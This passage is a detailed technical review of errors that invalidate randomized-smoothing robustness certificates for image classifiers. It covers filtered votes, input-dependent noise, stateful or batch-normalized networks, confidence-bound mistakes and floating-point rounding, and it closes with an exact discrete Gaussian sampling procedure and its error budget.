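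1. Choose 128 images by a hash of their index numbers, so that neither the labels nor the network's output can influence the choice.
2. For each of the 107 with a positive claimed radius, run a gradient-based attack from four starting points, with 150 steps and 256 noisy copies per step.
3. Test eight candidates per image on 50,000 fresh copies each, and keep the best one.
4. If the label appears to change, draw 250,000 new copies around the original and another 250,000 around the candidate, and test at each point whether the winning label beats all nine others.

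All twelve images that reached step 4 passed. The tests account for all 128 images together, so the chance that any of the twelve is a mistake is at most 0.001. The distances to the changed images were 86% to 99% of the claimed radius, even when Khilji and colleagues replaced that radius with a lower bound from the fresh copies. In one case, the classifier labels a photograph as a horse, with horse leading deer by 95% of the kept votes. In the changed image, at a distance of 0.467 and inside a radius of at least 0.474, deer leads by 24%.

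Nine of the twelve are among the 80 images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at some positive radius, so at least 11% of those certificates are false. The true share could be higher, because the attack may have missed cases, and it could differ for other networks and thresholds.

In a further check on CIFAR-10, Khilji and colleagues picked images whose label differed with and without the filter, and confirmed false certificates for four of them with a million copies at each point. Around one of these four images, the filter kept 52,295 copies labelled horse and 965 labelled dog. At a distance of 0.458, it kept 7,182 labelled horse and 17,611 labelled dog. The claimed radius was at least 0.510, but the first pair of counts supports a radius of at most about 0.18.

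These are the strongest published cases of false certificates for a trained network, since nobody designed the network to produce them. Khilji and colleagues did not examine the graph certificate, but its proof appears to have a similar gap. It weights each group of noisy graphs by the probability that a noisy graph falls into the group, when it should use the probability that a kept graph does.

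### Filters that need no correction

A filter is harmless if the set of points it keeps is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two kept points is also kept. For example, a program may discard every noisy copy with a pixel value outside a fixed range and still use the vote shares among the remaining copies. Khilji and colleagues derive this condition from a known result about Gaussian distributions restricted to convex sets. The restriction makes the distribution narrower, so moving its centre changes the probabilities no faster than before.

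In the one-dimensional example, the confidence filter keeps only values below −1 or above 1. When the noise is centred at 0 with variance 1, the kept values have a variance of about 2.5. The share of kept values on each side changes quickly as the centre moves.

Some filters that are not convex still keep the variance low. Khilji and colleagues built one that measures each noisy copy along a single direction and keeps it only if the result falls into one of two bands, both within σ of a fixed point. This limits the variance to at most σ², so the kept votes still give a valid radius, though by a different formula. On 2,000 images from another CIFAR-10 successor, this formula certified 892 correctly at radius 0.2, compared with 725 when the discarded copies were counted in the total and 948 for smoothing without a filter.

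Unlike discarding noisy copies, changing them with a fixed function is safe, because the function becomes part of F. For example, a program may clip a noisy copy to the valid range or clean it with another network before passing it to F. The other half of *AuditVotes*, which repairs noisy graphs before classifying them, is sound for this reason.

### A separate noise level for each input

Heavy noise may make a classifier mislabel an input near the decision boundary, while an input far from it could tolerate more noise and get a larger radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) gives this as the reason researchers proposed noise levels that vary with the input. The code needs one extra loop, which certifies each image at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and reports the largest radius.

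Comparing noise levels over a whole test set is harmless, because each run evaluates a single smoothed classifier. Choosing the noise level σ separately for each image can invalidate the certificates, because the votes at x certify only the classifier that uses x's noise level everywhere. When an attacker submits x + δ, the program chooses a level for x + δ and cannot recover the level for x, because it never received x.

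A small difference in σ can void the certificate, because noise with many coordinates has a nearly constant length. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates, the noise has length 27.7 ± 0.35 at σ = 0.5 and 30.5 ± 0.39 at σ = 0.55. Let F return A if the noisy copy is within 29.1 of the image x, and B otherwise. If the program uses σ = 0.5 at x, more than 99.9% of the votes go to A, which certifies a radius of about 1.5. If it uses σ = 0.55 at a point 0.01 away, more than 99.9% of the votes there go to B.

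Smaller differences in the noise level σ matter as inputs get larger. A 1% change in σ moves the typical noise length by 0.8 standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and by 5.5 on ImageNet. *SmoothMix* (2021) proves more generally that, for the worst base classifier, the probability of the original label at a neighbouring input with a different noise level has an upper limit inversely proportional to the number of coordinates, however close the two inputs are. The noise level must therefore be almost constant within the certified region.

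Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, also found that the existing methods lacked formal guarantees, so their certificates were not justified. To fix this, they limited the percentage by which σ may change per unit of distance and derived certificates that allow for the change. Their design eased some of the problems of ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but they wrote that it needed further improvement. According to the *Overview*, the design did not notably raise certified accuracy compared with a constant σ.

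The error has persisted since these analyses were published. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that recent methods let the noise depend on the input and even on the attacker's change to it, although the theorem requires the same noise distribution at the original and the changed input.

A program can also pick σ from a short list with a second smoothed classifier, which always uses the same noise level, and certify that the choice is constant within a radius r₁. If the label at the chosen σ has a certified radius r₂, the final label is constant within the smaller of r₁ and r₂. The second classifier needs its own votes and a share of α, and r₁ may be small for exactly the inputs where the choice matters.

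### Classifiers that remember earlier calls

Voráček and Hein give an example of what goes wrong when F's answers depend on earlier calls. Their base classifier ignores its input and returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards.

With the usual settings, each certificate takes 100,100 calls, so the program certifies label 0 at radius 3.81σ for the first nine inputs. The tenth gets 99,000 votes for 0 and 1,000 for 1, which gives a radius of 2.29σ. Every later input gets label 1 at 3.81σ. If the eleventh input is the same image as the first, the program has certified both labels for it, and the attacker does not need to change anything.

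A dishonest supplier could set the counter so that the classifier changes its behaviour only after an audit. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about a billion calls, so a classifier that changes after that many would pass.

### Batch normalization in training mode

Ordinary networks can also carry information from one copy to another. Many image networks, including the ResNets that researchers usually smooth, contain batch normalization layers. In training mode, such a layer subtracts the current batch's average from each value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It also updates a running record of both. In evaluation mode, the layer uses the stored record instead, so the rest of the batch doesn't affect how it treats each copy. A new PyTorch network starts in training mode, and the programmer has to switch it to evaluation mode with a separate command.

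If the programmer forgets to switch batch normalization to evaluation mode, F's vote on one noisy copy depends on all the others in the batch. In a certification run, a batch typically consists of 1,000 noisy copies of the same image, so the batch average is almost equal to that image. The network therefore applies one function around x and a different one around x + δ.

A network with a single input number shows how large the error can be. With σ = 0.5, one path through the network normalizes the noisy value across the batch, and another passes it on unchanged. The network multiplies the normalized value by 0.5 and subtracts it from the unchanged one, which leaves the batch average, within about 0.02 of x. It returns A when this result is below 0.5 and B otherwise. Practically every noisy copy of x = 0.4 therefore gets the vote A, and the program certifies a radius of 1.9, although the boundary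 is only 0.1 away.

A supplier could use the same trick on whole images. Averaging 1,000 noisy copies of an image with σ = 0.5 reduces the noise to about four brightness steps per pixel value, and an ordinary network can often classify the result. The product would get nearly unanimous votes and radii close to the maximum, even though the network inside has no defence against adversarial examples.

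An accidental error of this kind would probably be easier to notice. Normalizing over copies of a single image removes much of what distinguishes it from other images, so accuracy is likely to fall.

The shared average also makes the votes in a batch depend on each other. In the extreme case, all 1,000 copies in a batch get the same label, so 100,000 votes amount to only 100 independent ones. If each batch gets label A with probability 0.97, all 100 batches get it in about 5% of runs. The program then certifies a radius of 3.81σ, although the true probability supports only 1.88σ. The failure probability is about fifty times the stated α.

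Leaving on dropout, which switches off random units during training, does less harm. Each copy normally gets its own random selection of units, so the votes stay independent and F is a random function, which the theorem allows. The product must then keep dropout on too. Some forms of quantization are more dangerous because they set the rounding scale from the largest value in the current batch, so one extreme copy changes how coarsely the machine rounds all the others.

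A simple test catches most accidents. The auditor puts the network in evaluation mode, runs the same noisy copies twice in differently shuffled batches, and compares the labels copy by copy. The labels should all agree, apart from rare near-ties that rounding decides. The auditor should also check that the run leaves the network's stored values unchanged.

The test cannot detect a classifier that counts its calls and changes its behavior only on the billionth. If the supplier is untrusted, the auditor should accept only weights, load them into the auditor's own code for a standard architecture, and make sure that this code stores nothing between calls.

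## Confidence bounds and the step from votes to a radius

Once the votes are valid samples, the program uses the count k of votes for label A and the total n to compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability of A, and then computes the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). The total n must include every noisy copy the program drew, even those a filter discards. The code is only a few lines, mostly library calls, and when it is wrong it usually still prints a plausible radius.

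### Exact and approximate bounds

To compute the Clopper–Pearson bound, a program solves this equation for p:

Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α.

The left side is the probability of k or more votes for A, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of n. If the true probability is below p, a count of k or more has probability less than α, so the program overstates the true probability only in such runs. Libraries compute p as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

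The simpler Hoeffding bound, which Voráček and Hein used in their one-line demonstration, is also valid. But with 100,000 votes, it subtracts 0.0059 from every observed vote share, although near-unanimous counts vary much less than evenly split ones. This makes the certified radius much smaller than it could be for near-unanimous votes, which allow the largest radii.

Two shortcuts are not valid. A program may put the observed share k/n straight into the radius formula, which overstates the radius in about half of all runs. Or it may use the normal approximation taught in introductory statistics,

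p = k/n − z √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n),

with z = 3.09 for α = 0.001. When all votes agree, k/n is 1 and the square root is 0, so both shortcuts return p = 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. The table gives the radius in units of σ for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001:

| Votes for A | Observed share | Normal approximation | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | infinite | infinite | 3.81 | 2.52 |
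| 99,999 | 4.26 | 3.94 | 3.74 | 2.52 |
| 99,990 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| 99,900 | 3.09 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 2.46 |
| 99,000 | 2.33 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.15 |

The normal approximation is harmless at 99,000 votes out of 100,000 but fails near unanimity, where smoothing gives its largest radii. If the true vote probability is 0.99999, all 100,000 votes agree in 37% of runs, and the program then reports an infinite radius, although the theorem supports only 4.26σ. If the true probability is 0.9999, the approximate lower bound exceeds that value in about 1% of runs, ten times the stated α. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, also warns about approximate intervals when probabilities are extreme or samples are small.

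When all n votes agree, no fixed rule can give a higher valid lower bound than Clopper–Pearson. Suppose a rule returns the bound b in that case. If the true probability is just below b, the votes all agree with probability almost bⁿ, and the rule then overstates the true probability. This may happen with probability at most α, so b can be at most α^(1/n), which is the Clopper–Pearson value. A certified-accuracy curve that continues past the corresponding radius points to a mistake in the code.

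Voráček found a way past the ceiling by adding randomness. Because the count is a whole number, the Clopper–Pearson bound usually errs less often than α allows, and it never errs when the true probability is above 0.99993. He draws a random number w between 0 and 1 and solves

P(count above k) + w · P(count equal to k) = α.

For a unanimous vote, this gives p = (α/w)^(1/n). The radius is 3.81σ for w = 1, 3.84σ for w = 0.5 and 3.91σ for w = 0.1. He proves that this bound fails with probability exactly α and that no valid bound is tighter.

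The gain is small. If w falls below 0.001, the radius for a unanimous vote is infinite. This is valid because it uses up the allowed failures, but even one infinite radius makes the average radius over a test set infinite unless the program caps it. Redrawing w until it is small voids the guarantee.

### The library call

Python programs commonly get the bound from the function `proportion_confint` in the statistics library statsmodels. It returns a two-sided interval, with a lower and an upper end that may each fail with probability α/2. A certificate needs only the lower end, so the program should pass 2α. Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, print the call in their adaptation of the procedure of Cohen and colleagues:

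`proportion_confint(k, n, alpha=2*alpha, method="beta")[0]`

The method "beta" is Clopper–Pearson, and the final [0] selects the lower end. The function's default method is the normal approximation, and its default α is 0.05. Each part of the call therefore matters, as the radii for 100,000 unanimous votes show:

| Slip | Radius | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.81σ | Sound |
| Passing α instead of 2α | 3.79σ | Sound, slightly smaller radius |
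| Leaving out α | 3.96σ | Fails with probability up to 2.5% |
| Using the confidence level 0.999 as α | 5.61σ | Bound is almost always too high |
| Leaving out the method | infinite | Unsound |
| Taking the upper end | infinite | Unsound |

Only the error in the second row is safe. It is easy to confuse 0.001 with 0.999, because papers describe the function by its confidence level, 1 − α, while the library function takes α.

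### Choosing the label from the same votes

The standard procedure picks the candidate label from 100 votes and then counts a fresh batch. A program could skip the 100 votes and bound the probability of whichever label leads in the main batch, but this can double the failure probability.

Suppose the base classifier returns A and B with probability 1/2 each. A label fixed in advance gets a bound above 1/2 only if it receives at least about 50,490 of the 100,000 votes, which happens with probability at most α. The leading label reaches that count if either A or B does, and both cannot do so in the same run, so the probabilities add up to at most 2α, or 0.2%. Having more labels does not raise this total much, because at most two can have a probability close to 1/2.

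### Repeated attempts

A fresh batch does not help if the program certifies the same input again and again. Suppose an input's true radius is 0.499 and a user wants a certificate for 0.5. Each run wrongly grants it with probability up to 0.001. A user who tries 100 seeds and keeps the best result succeeds with probability up to

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. A script that restarts whenever the program abstains has the same effect.

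If the number of attempts is fixed in advance, dividing α among them solves the problem. With 100 attempts at α/100 each, the total failure probability stays below α, and the largest possible radius falls only from 3.81σ to 3.68σ.

Adding votes to an inconclusive run is also a repeated attempt. Voráček notes that a program that has computed its bound after 100,000 votes has used up its failure budget and cannot carry out another test. If a program keeps adding votes forever and recomputes an ordinary bound at the same α each time, it is certain to overstate the probability at some point. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, by which the running average of random votes repeatedly strays from its mean by slightly more than an ordinary bound allows.

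### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives a bound after every vote, and all of these bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. The program can therefore check the votes any number of times and use them to decide when to stop.

One of Voráček's two constructions recomputes the Clopper–Pearson bound each time the number of votes doubles and allows the kth computation a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities never total more than α, however long the run lasts. Between computations the last bound remains valid. After 131,072 unanimous votes, the eighteenth computation gives a radius of 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ for a single bound at the full α.

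His other construction imagines a gambler who bets on the votes. For each candidate value p, the odds would be fair if p were the true probability of a vote for A: a winning bet on A returns 1/p times the stake, and a winning bet on "not A" returns 1/(1 − p) times the stake. Before each vote, the gambler splits the whole fortune between the two bets, putting a share of (H + ½)/(t + 1) on A if H of the t votes so far were for A.

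If p is the true probability, the fortune does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α times its starting value is at most α. The program therefore rules out every p for which the fortune has reached 1,000 times its starting value. Because the stakes do not depend on p, the program needs to play only once, and it finds the ends of the remaining range by binary search. After t unanimous votes the fortune is about 1/(√(πt) · pᵗ), so after 100,000 unanimous votes the lower bound on p is about 0.99987 and the radius is 3.65σ.

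Confidence sequences can save votes when the question is whether a given radius r holds, rather than how large the radius is. The program only has to determine whether the true probability exceeds Φ(r/σ), and for most inputs this is clear early. For example, determining whether a probability of 0.5 is above 0.4 takes 1,000 votes for an error probability of about two in a billion.

Voráček compared his sequences with a 2022 method by Horváth and colleagues, which computes bounds after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes at α/4 each. The table shows the average number of votes per image on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1:

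| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Recomputing at growing intervals | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

Betting saved between 40% and 73% of the votes. On a retrained network it saved only 17% to 47%, so the gain depends a good deal on the network. In both cases the program uses a few thousand votes instead of 100,000.

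An input whose probability lies almost exactly at the threshold could keep the program running forever, so the program needs a maximum number of votes, after which it abstains. It must also report the confidence sequence's own bound, because stopping at a favourable moment and computing a Clopper–Pearson bound from the final count would bring back the error that the sequence prevents.

### Bounds on two labels at once

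The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) certifies no radius if label A gets less than half of the votes, but the two-label formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), can. For example, if the base classifier returns A on 40% of the noisy copies and each of nine other labels on 6.7%, the two-label formula gives 0.62σ. The choice of formula matters most with heavy noise, which spreads the votes over many labels. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček got an average certified radius of 0.61 with bounds on both p_A and p_B, and 0.50 with a bound on p_A alone.

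The formula requires a lower bound p_A and an upper bound p_B that hold at the same time. If each may fail with probability α, the certificate may fail with probability up to 2α. The Bonferroni correction keeps the total at or below α by dividing α by the number of bounds. It works even when the bounds depend on each other, as they do here because each sample votes for only one label.

Researchers disagree about how many bounds must share α. Voráček uses two, one for A and one for whichever other label has the most votes, and gives each α/2. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, argue that this is an error because α/2 does not control the risk when there are more than two labels. They point to a counterexample and give each of the c labels α/c. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels and α = 0.001, each bound may then fail with probability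 at most one in a million.

Voráček's version appears to be correct, provided the program chose A from a separate batch. Let B be the label that truly comes second. The program does not know B, but B does not depend on the votes, so an upper bound computed from B's own count is too low with probability at most α/2. The program uses the highest count among A's rivals, which is at least B's count, so its upper bound is at least as high. The lower bound for A also fails with probability at most α/2, so the probability that either bound fails is at most α for any number of labels.

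The α/c rule guarantees that the intervals for all labels are correct simultaneously, which is more than the radius needs. But in the plain version of their method, Delattre and colleagues also choose A from the votes they use for the bounds. A is then not fixed in advance, so the short proof doesn't apply, and correcting for every label is the safe choice.

They reduce the cost by grouping labels. A first batch of 100 votes determines the leading label, the runner-up and a group that contains all the rest. If the group has more votes than the runner-up, the program takes labels out of it, largest first, until it no longer does. A second batch of 10,000 votes then gives one bound for each of the resulting groups, usually three to five in total, at α divided by that number. For a unanimous vote, I compare the options at 10,000 votes:

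| Failure probability per bound | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| α, one bound only | 3.20σ |
| α/2 | 3.17σ |
| α/3, three groups | 3.16σ |
| α/1,000, every ImageNet label | 2.99σ |

In their experiments, the single bound did better with light noise, the two-label radius did better with heavy noise, and grouping came close to the better of the two. A program that computes both radii at the full α and reports the larger one brings the failure probability back up towards 2α. It can instead compute p_A and p_B at α/2 each and replace p_B with 1 − p_A whenever that is smaller. This gives the same benefit while keeping the total failure probability within α.

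Liang tried to avoid the Bonferroni correction by estimating the difference between the two labels directly. On CIFAR-10, his method certifies 53.8% of images at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, while exact bounds with the correction certify none at 3.0 or above. Dropping a correction for ten labels can raise the maximum certifiable radius only slightly, so a valid bound cannot still certify 53.8% at 4.5. The method appears to have given unanimous votes an unlimited radius.

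### Predicted radii

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid most of the voting by training a second network to predict vote shares from the clean image. Its training data come from running the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each training image. To certify a new image, their program multiplies the predicted share by 100,000 and passes the result to the Clopper–Pearson routine as if it were a count. The program collects real votes only to check that the smoothed classifier returns the same label. Certification time falls from 11.5 seconds per image to about 0.02.

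The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for the randomness of 100,000 votes. When a second network predicts the radius without those votes, α does not bound the network's error. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared predicted radii with sampled ones on CIFAR-10, counting only images for which both exceeded 0.25. The prediction was too high for 18.7% to 22.9% of the test images, depending on σ and the size of the network, and the average excess was 27% to 37%.

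They point out that a predicted radius above the sampled one may still be below the radius that the true probability supports, because sampling understates the radius. This is true but explains little of the overestimation, since at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.53, which is typical of the overestimated images, sampling 100,000 votes usually understates the radius by only 1% to 2%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues nevertheless call the results certified radii and say that the method provides robustness guarantees. They list the lack of a mathematical framework to support the second network's estimates as a limitation. Without one, the output is only a prediction of the certified radius. It could still help in choosing which images to give a full run, or how many votes to draw for each, as long as the final bound comes from fresh votes.

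Delattre and colleagues are more careful with a similar quantity. They derive a larger radius for base classifiers that change slowly near the input. This radius requires a limit on how fast the classifier can change, which they estimate by searching for the steepest change. Because a search can miss the steepest point, which would make the radius too large, they describe the resulting curve as an approximation rather than a guarantee.

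### Units and rounding in the radius formula

The σ in the radius formula must be in the same units as the radius. Image programs often divide pixel values by their standard deviation, around 0.25, before running the network. If a program adds noise with σ = 0.5 after this division, the noise has σ = 0.125 in the original units. A unanimous vote then supports a radius of 0.48, but a program that uses σ = 0.5 in the formula reports 1.9, which is four times too large.

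Rounding matters much less, unless the program uses very low precision. A small error in p changes the radius by that error times σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Near p = 0.99993 the curve is so low that Φ⁻¹ magnifies errors about 3,600 times. The effect depends on the number format:

- In float64, rounding p changes it by at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the radius by about 2 × 10⁻¹³σ.
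- In float32, rounding changes p by up to 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the radius by about 10⁻⁴σ.
- In float16, every value above about 0.99976 rounds to 1, so the radius for a unanimous vote becomes infinite.

A program that runs the network in half precision should therefore not store p in half precision. Storing 1 − p instead of p avoids most of the loss, because floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1. In float32, this cuts the error for a unanimous vote to about 10⁻⁸σ.

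Small errors can still make the reported radius larger than the one the formula gives. Jin and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic can prevent this. Suppose a formula for the radius is sound in real arithmetic and each of its operations has an interval version. If the program runs every operation in interval arithmetic and reports the lower end of the final interval, the reported radius is sound, because any radius smaller than a sound one is also sound.

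A linear classifier has an exact radius of |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where w is the weight vector and b is a constant. Attacks had found adversarial examples inside the computed radii, but they no longer succeeded on randomly generated linear classifiers when the radii were computed with an interval arithmetic library.

Subtracting a small constant from the radius is not a general substitute. For linear classifiers, the rounding error grows with the number of inputs and the size of their values. Jin and colleagues built a case with inputs of 3.3 billion in which the error reached about 1,000. They also note that one can easily construct a classifier that has adversarial examples within the radius even after 0.1 is subtracted from it.

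The smoothing radius is easier to control, because it depends only on k, n, α and σ. Applying the theorem requires interval versions of the beta quantile and of Φ⁻¹, which ordinary statistics libraries do not provide. A program can avoid both inverse functions by proposing a radius and checking it in the forward direction. For a unanimous vote and a proposed radius R, the check is whether

Φ(R/σ)ⁿ ≤ α.

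With 100,000 votes, a radius of 3.811σ passes because the left side is about 0.00099, and 3.812σ fails because the left side is about 0.00102. The program rounds the left side up, so rounding can only make it reject a radius it could have accepted. For n = 100,000 there are only 100,001 possible counts, so an implementer can calculate each radius once in high precision, round it down and store the results in a table.

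## A sound implementation with exact discrete sampling

Two errors at the start of the procedure remain. Rounding inside the Gaussian sampler distorts the noise, and rounding in the addition leaves traces of the input in the noisy copy. Voráček and Hein remove both by never producing a Gaussian value. They add rounding in front of the network, so that it receives only whole brightness steps, and they draw those steps directly from random integers. The program does no floating-point arithmetic until the noisy copy is finished.

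### The procedure

An 8-bit image stores each pixel value x as a whole number from 0 to 255. The steps below use these units, so a noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 127.5. The function g rounds any real number to the nearest whole number from −k to k + 255, where the implementer chooses k. Values outside that range go to the nearer endpoint.

The program prepares one table for each noise level:

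1. For every whole number i from −(k + 255) to k + 254, compute the breakpoint 2⁶⁴ · Φ((i + ½)/σ). This is the probability that Gaussian noise rounds to i or less, scaled to the range of a 64-bit integer.
2. Round each breakpoint down and store it as an integer.

It then builds each noisy copy one pixel value at a time:

3. Draw a uniformly random integer s between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1.
4. If s equals a stored breakpoint, flag the whole copy. Otherwise take as the noise t the smallest i whose breakpoint lies above s, or k + 255 if there is none.
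5. Compute x + t, which is exact in integers, and clip the result to the range from −k to k + 255.

Finally, the program divides by 255, runs the network and counts the label as before. For CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein set k to 1,530, six times the brightness range, which gives a table of 3,570 breakpoints. A binary search finds the right one in twelve comparisons. For ImageNet, they doubled k. Any k gives a valid certificate, but a smaller k clips more of the noise and may change the network's accuracy.

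The breakpoints need more precision than float64 offers. Just below 1, neighbouring float64 numbers are 2⁻⁵³ apart, which is 2,048 steps on the 64-bit scale. Even if a library rounded every breakpoint correctly to float64, the errors over the 15 billion noise values of an ImageNet certificate could add up to a probability of about 0.0015, which is more than α. Voráček and Hein computed the breakpoints with the symbolic mathematics library SymPy, which took four to six minutes per table on one processor core. The comparison in step 4 must also stay in integers, because converting s to float64 discards its last 11 bits. PyTorch's 64-bit integers run from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, so a program using them must subtract 2⁶³ from every breakpoint.

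Deriving the array indices from these steps is safer than copying them from the pseudocode in the conference paper. Voráček and Hein store the breakpoint for i at position 255k − 255 + i, where k counts brightness ranges, not steps. This puts the first entry at position −510. The correct position is 255k + 255 + i. The workshop version stores its table consistently, so the first minus sign looks like a misprint.

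### Why the certificate holds

The table describes noise around a pixel value of 0, but the program uses it for every pixel value x. This is valid because x is a whole number. If ε is an exact Gaussian value, the nearest whole number to x + ε is x plus the nearest whole number to ε, except in exact ties, which have probability zero.

The table cuts the noise off at ±(k + 255). Noise of −(k + 255) takes even the brightest pixel, 255, down to −k, and any lower noise would also give −k after clipping. Noise of k + 255 takes even the darkest pixel, 0, up to the upper clipping limit, k + 255, and any higher noise would give the same value. The clipped sum therefore has exactly the distribution of g(x + ε), despite the cutoff.

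As explained earlier, the ordinary theorem also covers a classifier that rounds x + ε once and then runs F, so it gives the radius. If applying g and then F returns A with probability at least p, the smoothed label is A within distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of x. The program's votes have exactly the same distribution as this classifier's outputs, so they are a valid sample for estimating p.

The earlier attacks worked because the set of possible noisy values depended on the input. With exact sampling, the noisy values lie on the same grid for every image, and the probability of each grid point is the area under the Gaussian curve over the interval around it. Dividing by 255 still rounds, but it always rounds a given whole number the same way, so the division counts as part of F. A test for reachable values is then an ordinary function of the grid point.

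Voráček and Hein confirmed this on their own constructions. The one-line classifier that received a false radius of 1.26 at σ = 0.5 now gets a radius of 0.6, which is less than the 0.82 distance to the point with the opposite label. For the classifier that recognises stored test images, the adversarial changes no longer fall inside the certified radii.

### A grid with five brightness levels

Take an image format with only the levels 0 to 4, noise of σ = 2 levels, a grid that also runs from 0 to 4 (k = 0), and 8-bit random integers instead of 64-bit ones. Noise values between −4 and 4 are enough. The scaled breakpoint for i = −4 is 256 · Φ(−1.75) = 10.26, and the others follow in the same way:

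| Noise t | Scaled breakpoint above it | Draws that give t | Flagged draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 10.26 | 0–9 | 10 |
| −3 | 27.05 | 11–26 | 27 |
| −2 | 58.02 | 28–57 | 58 |
| −1 | 102.73 | 59–101 | 102 |
| 0 | 153.27 | 103–152 | 153 |
| 1 | 197.98 | 154–196 | 197 |
| 2 | 228.95 | 198–227 | 228 |
| 3 | 245.74 | 229–244 | 245 |
| 4 | none | 246–255 | none |

Suppose the pixel value is 3. A draw of 45 gives t = −2, and the network receives 1. A draw of 200 gives t = 2, and the program clips the sum from 5 to 4. A draw of 102 flags the copy. The first case illustrates the shift. The probability that 3 + ε rounds to 1 equals the probability that ε rounds to −2, because both happen when ε lies between −2.5 and −1.5. This probability is 0.121.

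The first row shows why flagging is needed. The draw 10 represents all real numbers from 10 up to 11. Those below 10.26 should give −4 and the rest −3, so the integer alone does not determine the answer. The interval for every other draw in the row lies entirely on one side of the breakpoint.

Voráček and Hein give a similar example in the workshop version of their paper, but they round the breakpoints up. For a breakpoint at 21.65, they flag 22 and accept 21, although 21 is the ambiguous draw under their convention. With 64-bit integers the difference hardly matters, but rounding down is just as easy and keeps the argument in the next section exact.

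### The error budget

Suppose an ideal sampler draws a real number u between 0 and 2⁶⁴, and the program uses only its whole part, s. If no breakpoint lies between s and s + 1, both return the same noise. They can differ only when s is flagged, and each breakpoint causes at most one value of s to be flagged. With n-bit integers, the probability of a flag on one pixel value is therefore at most the number of breakpoints divided by 2ⁿ.

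Voráček and Hein allow for 4,080 breakpoints, which is just under 2¹², so the bound per pixel value is 2^(12−n). An ImageNet copy has 150,528 values, and 100,000 copies have 1.5 × 10¹⁰, which is less than 2³⁴. The probability of a flag anywhere in the certificate is at most

2³⁴ · 2^(12−n) = 2^(46−n),

or about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for n = 64. With the larger k that they used for ImageNet, the table has 6,630 entries and the bound for 100,000 copies rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. For CIFAR-10 it is below 10⁻⁷. Integers of 32 bits would be too short, since about 12% of ImageNet copies would then carry a flag.

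A flagged copy counts as a vote against A, the label the program is certifying. The count for A can then never be higher than with the ideal sampler, so the Clopper–Pearson bound stays valid at the same α. Voráček and Hein's pseudocode leaves a flagged copy out of the tally but keeps it in the total number of votes, which has the same effect. A program that uses the two-label formula also has to add flagged copies to the runner-up's count.

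This budget covers even a base classifier designed to exploit the sampler. The ideal noisy copy here also comes from a finite grid, unlike an exact Gaussian sample. The program's distribution can therefore be compared with the ideal one point by point, and no classifier can gain more than the few millionths above.

The argument assumes perfectly random bits. In practice a cryptographically secure generator with a secret seed takes their place.

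### Cost and effect on the certificates

Drawing the noise this way is slower than calling a library sampler, but the program can use the same noise for every image. Voráček and Hein measured the time per image on one Tesla V100 graphics processor, in seconds:

| Procedure | CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | ImageNet, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 9.82 | 8.65 |
| Exact, one batch of noise at a time for all images | 9.87 | 8.67 |
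| Exact, stored noise reloaded for each image | 10.47 | 12.36 |
| Exact, fresh noise for each image | 31.70 | 129 |

The second row depends on a loop order in which the program draws a batch of noise, runs it on every test image, and only then draws the next batch. Reloading stored noise takes somewhat longer but needs fewer changes to existing code. The implementation changed two lines of a public code base and added one class.

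Generating fresh noise adds about 22 seconds to a CIFAR-10 certificate, which needs 307 million values, or roughly 14 million values a second. The delay matters more for a deployed product, which processes one image at a time. At that speed, generating the noise for a prediction from 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph takes about a second, while the network takes less than a tenth of a second. A product can store noise in advance, provided that nobody who chooses the inputs can learn it.

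The certificates hardly change. The table shows the percentage of test images certified with the correct label at σ = 0.5, for one of the networks on each dataset:

| Network and sampling | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, exact | 70.8 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 33.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 70.6 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 33.8 | 17.4 |
| ImageNet, exact | 59.7 | 54.9 | 50.9 | 42.8 | 33.0 |
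| ImageNet, standard | 59.8 | 54.8 | 50.7 | 42.9 | 32.3 |

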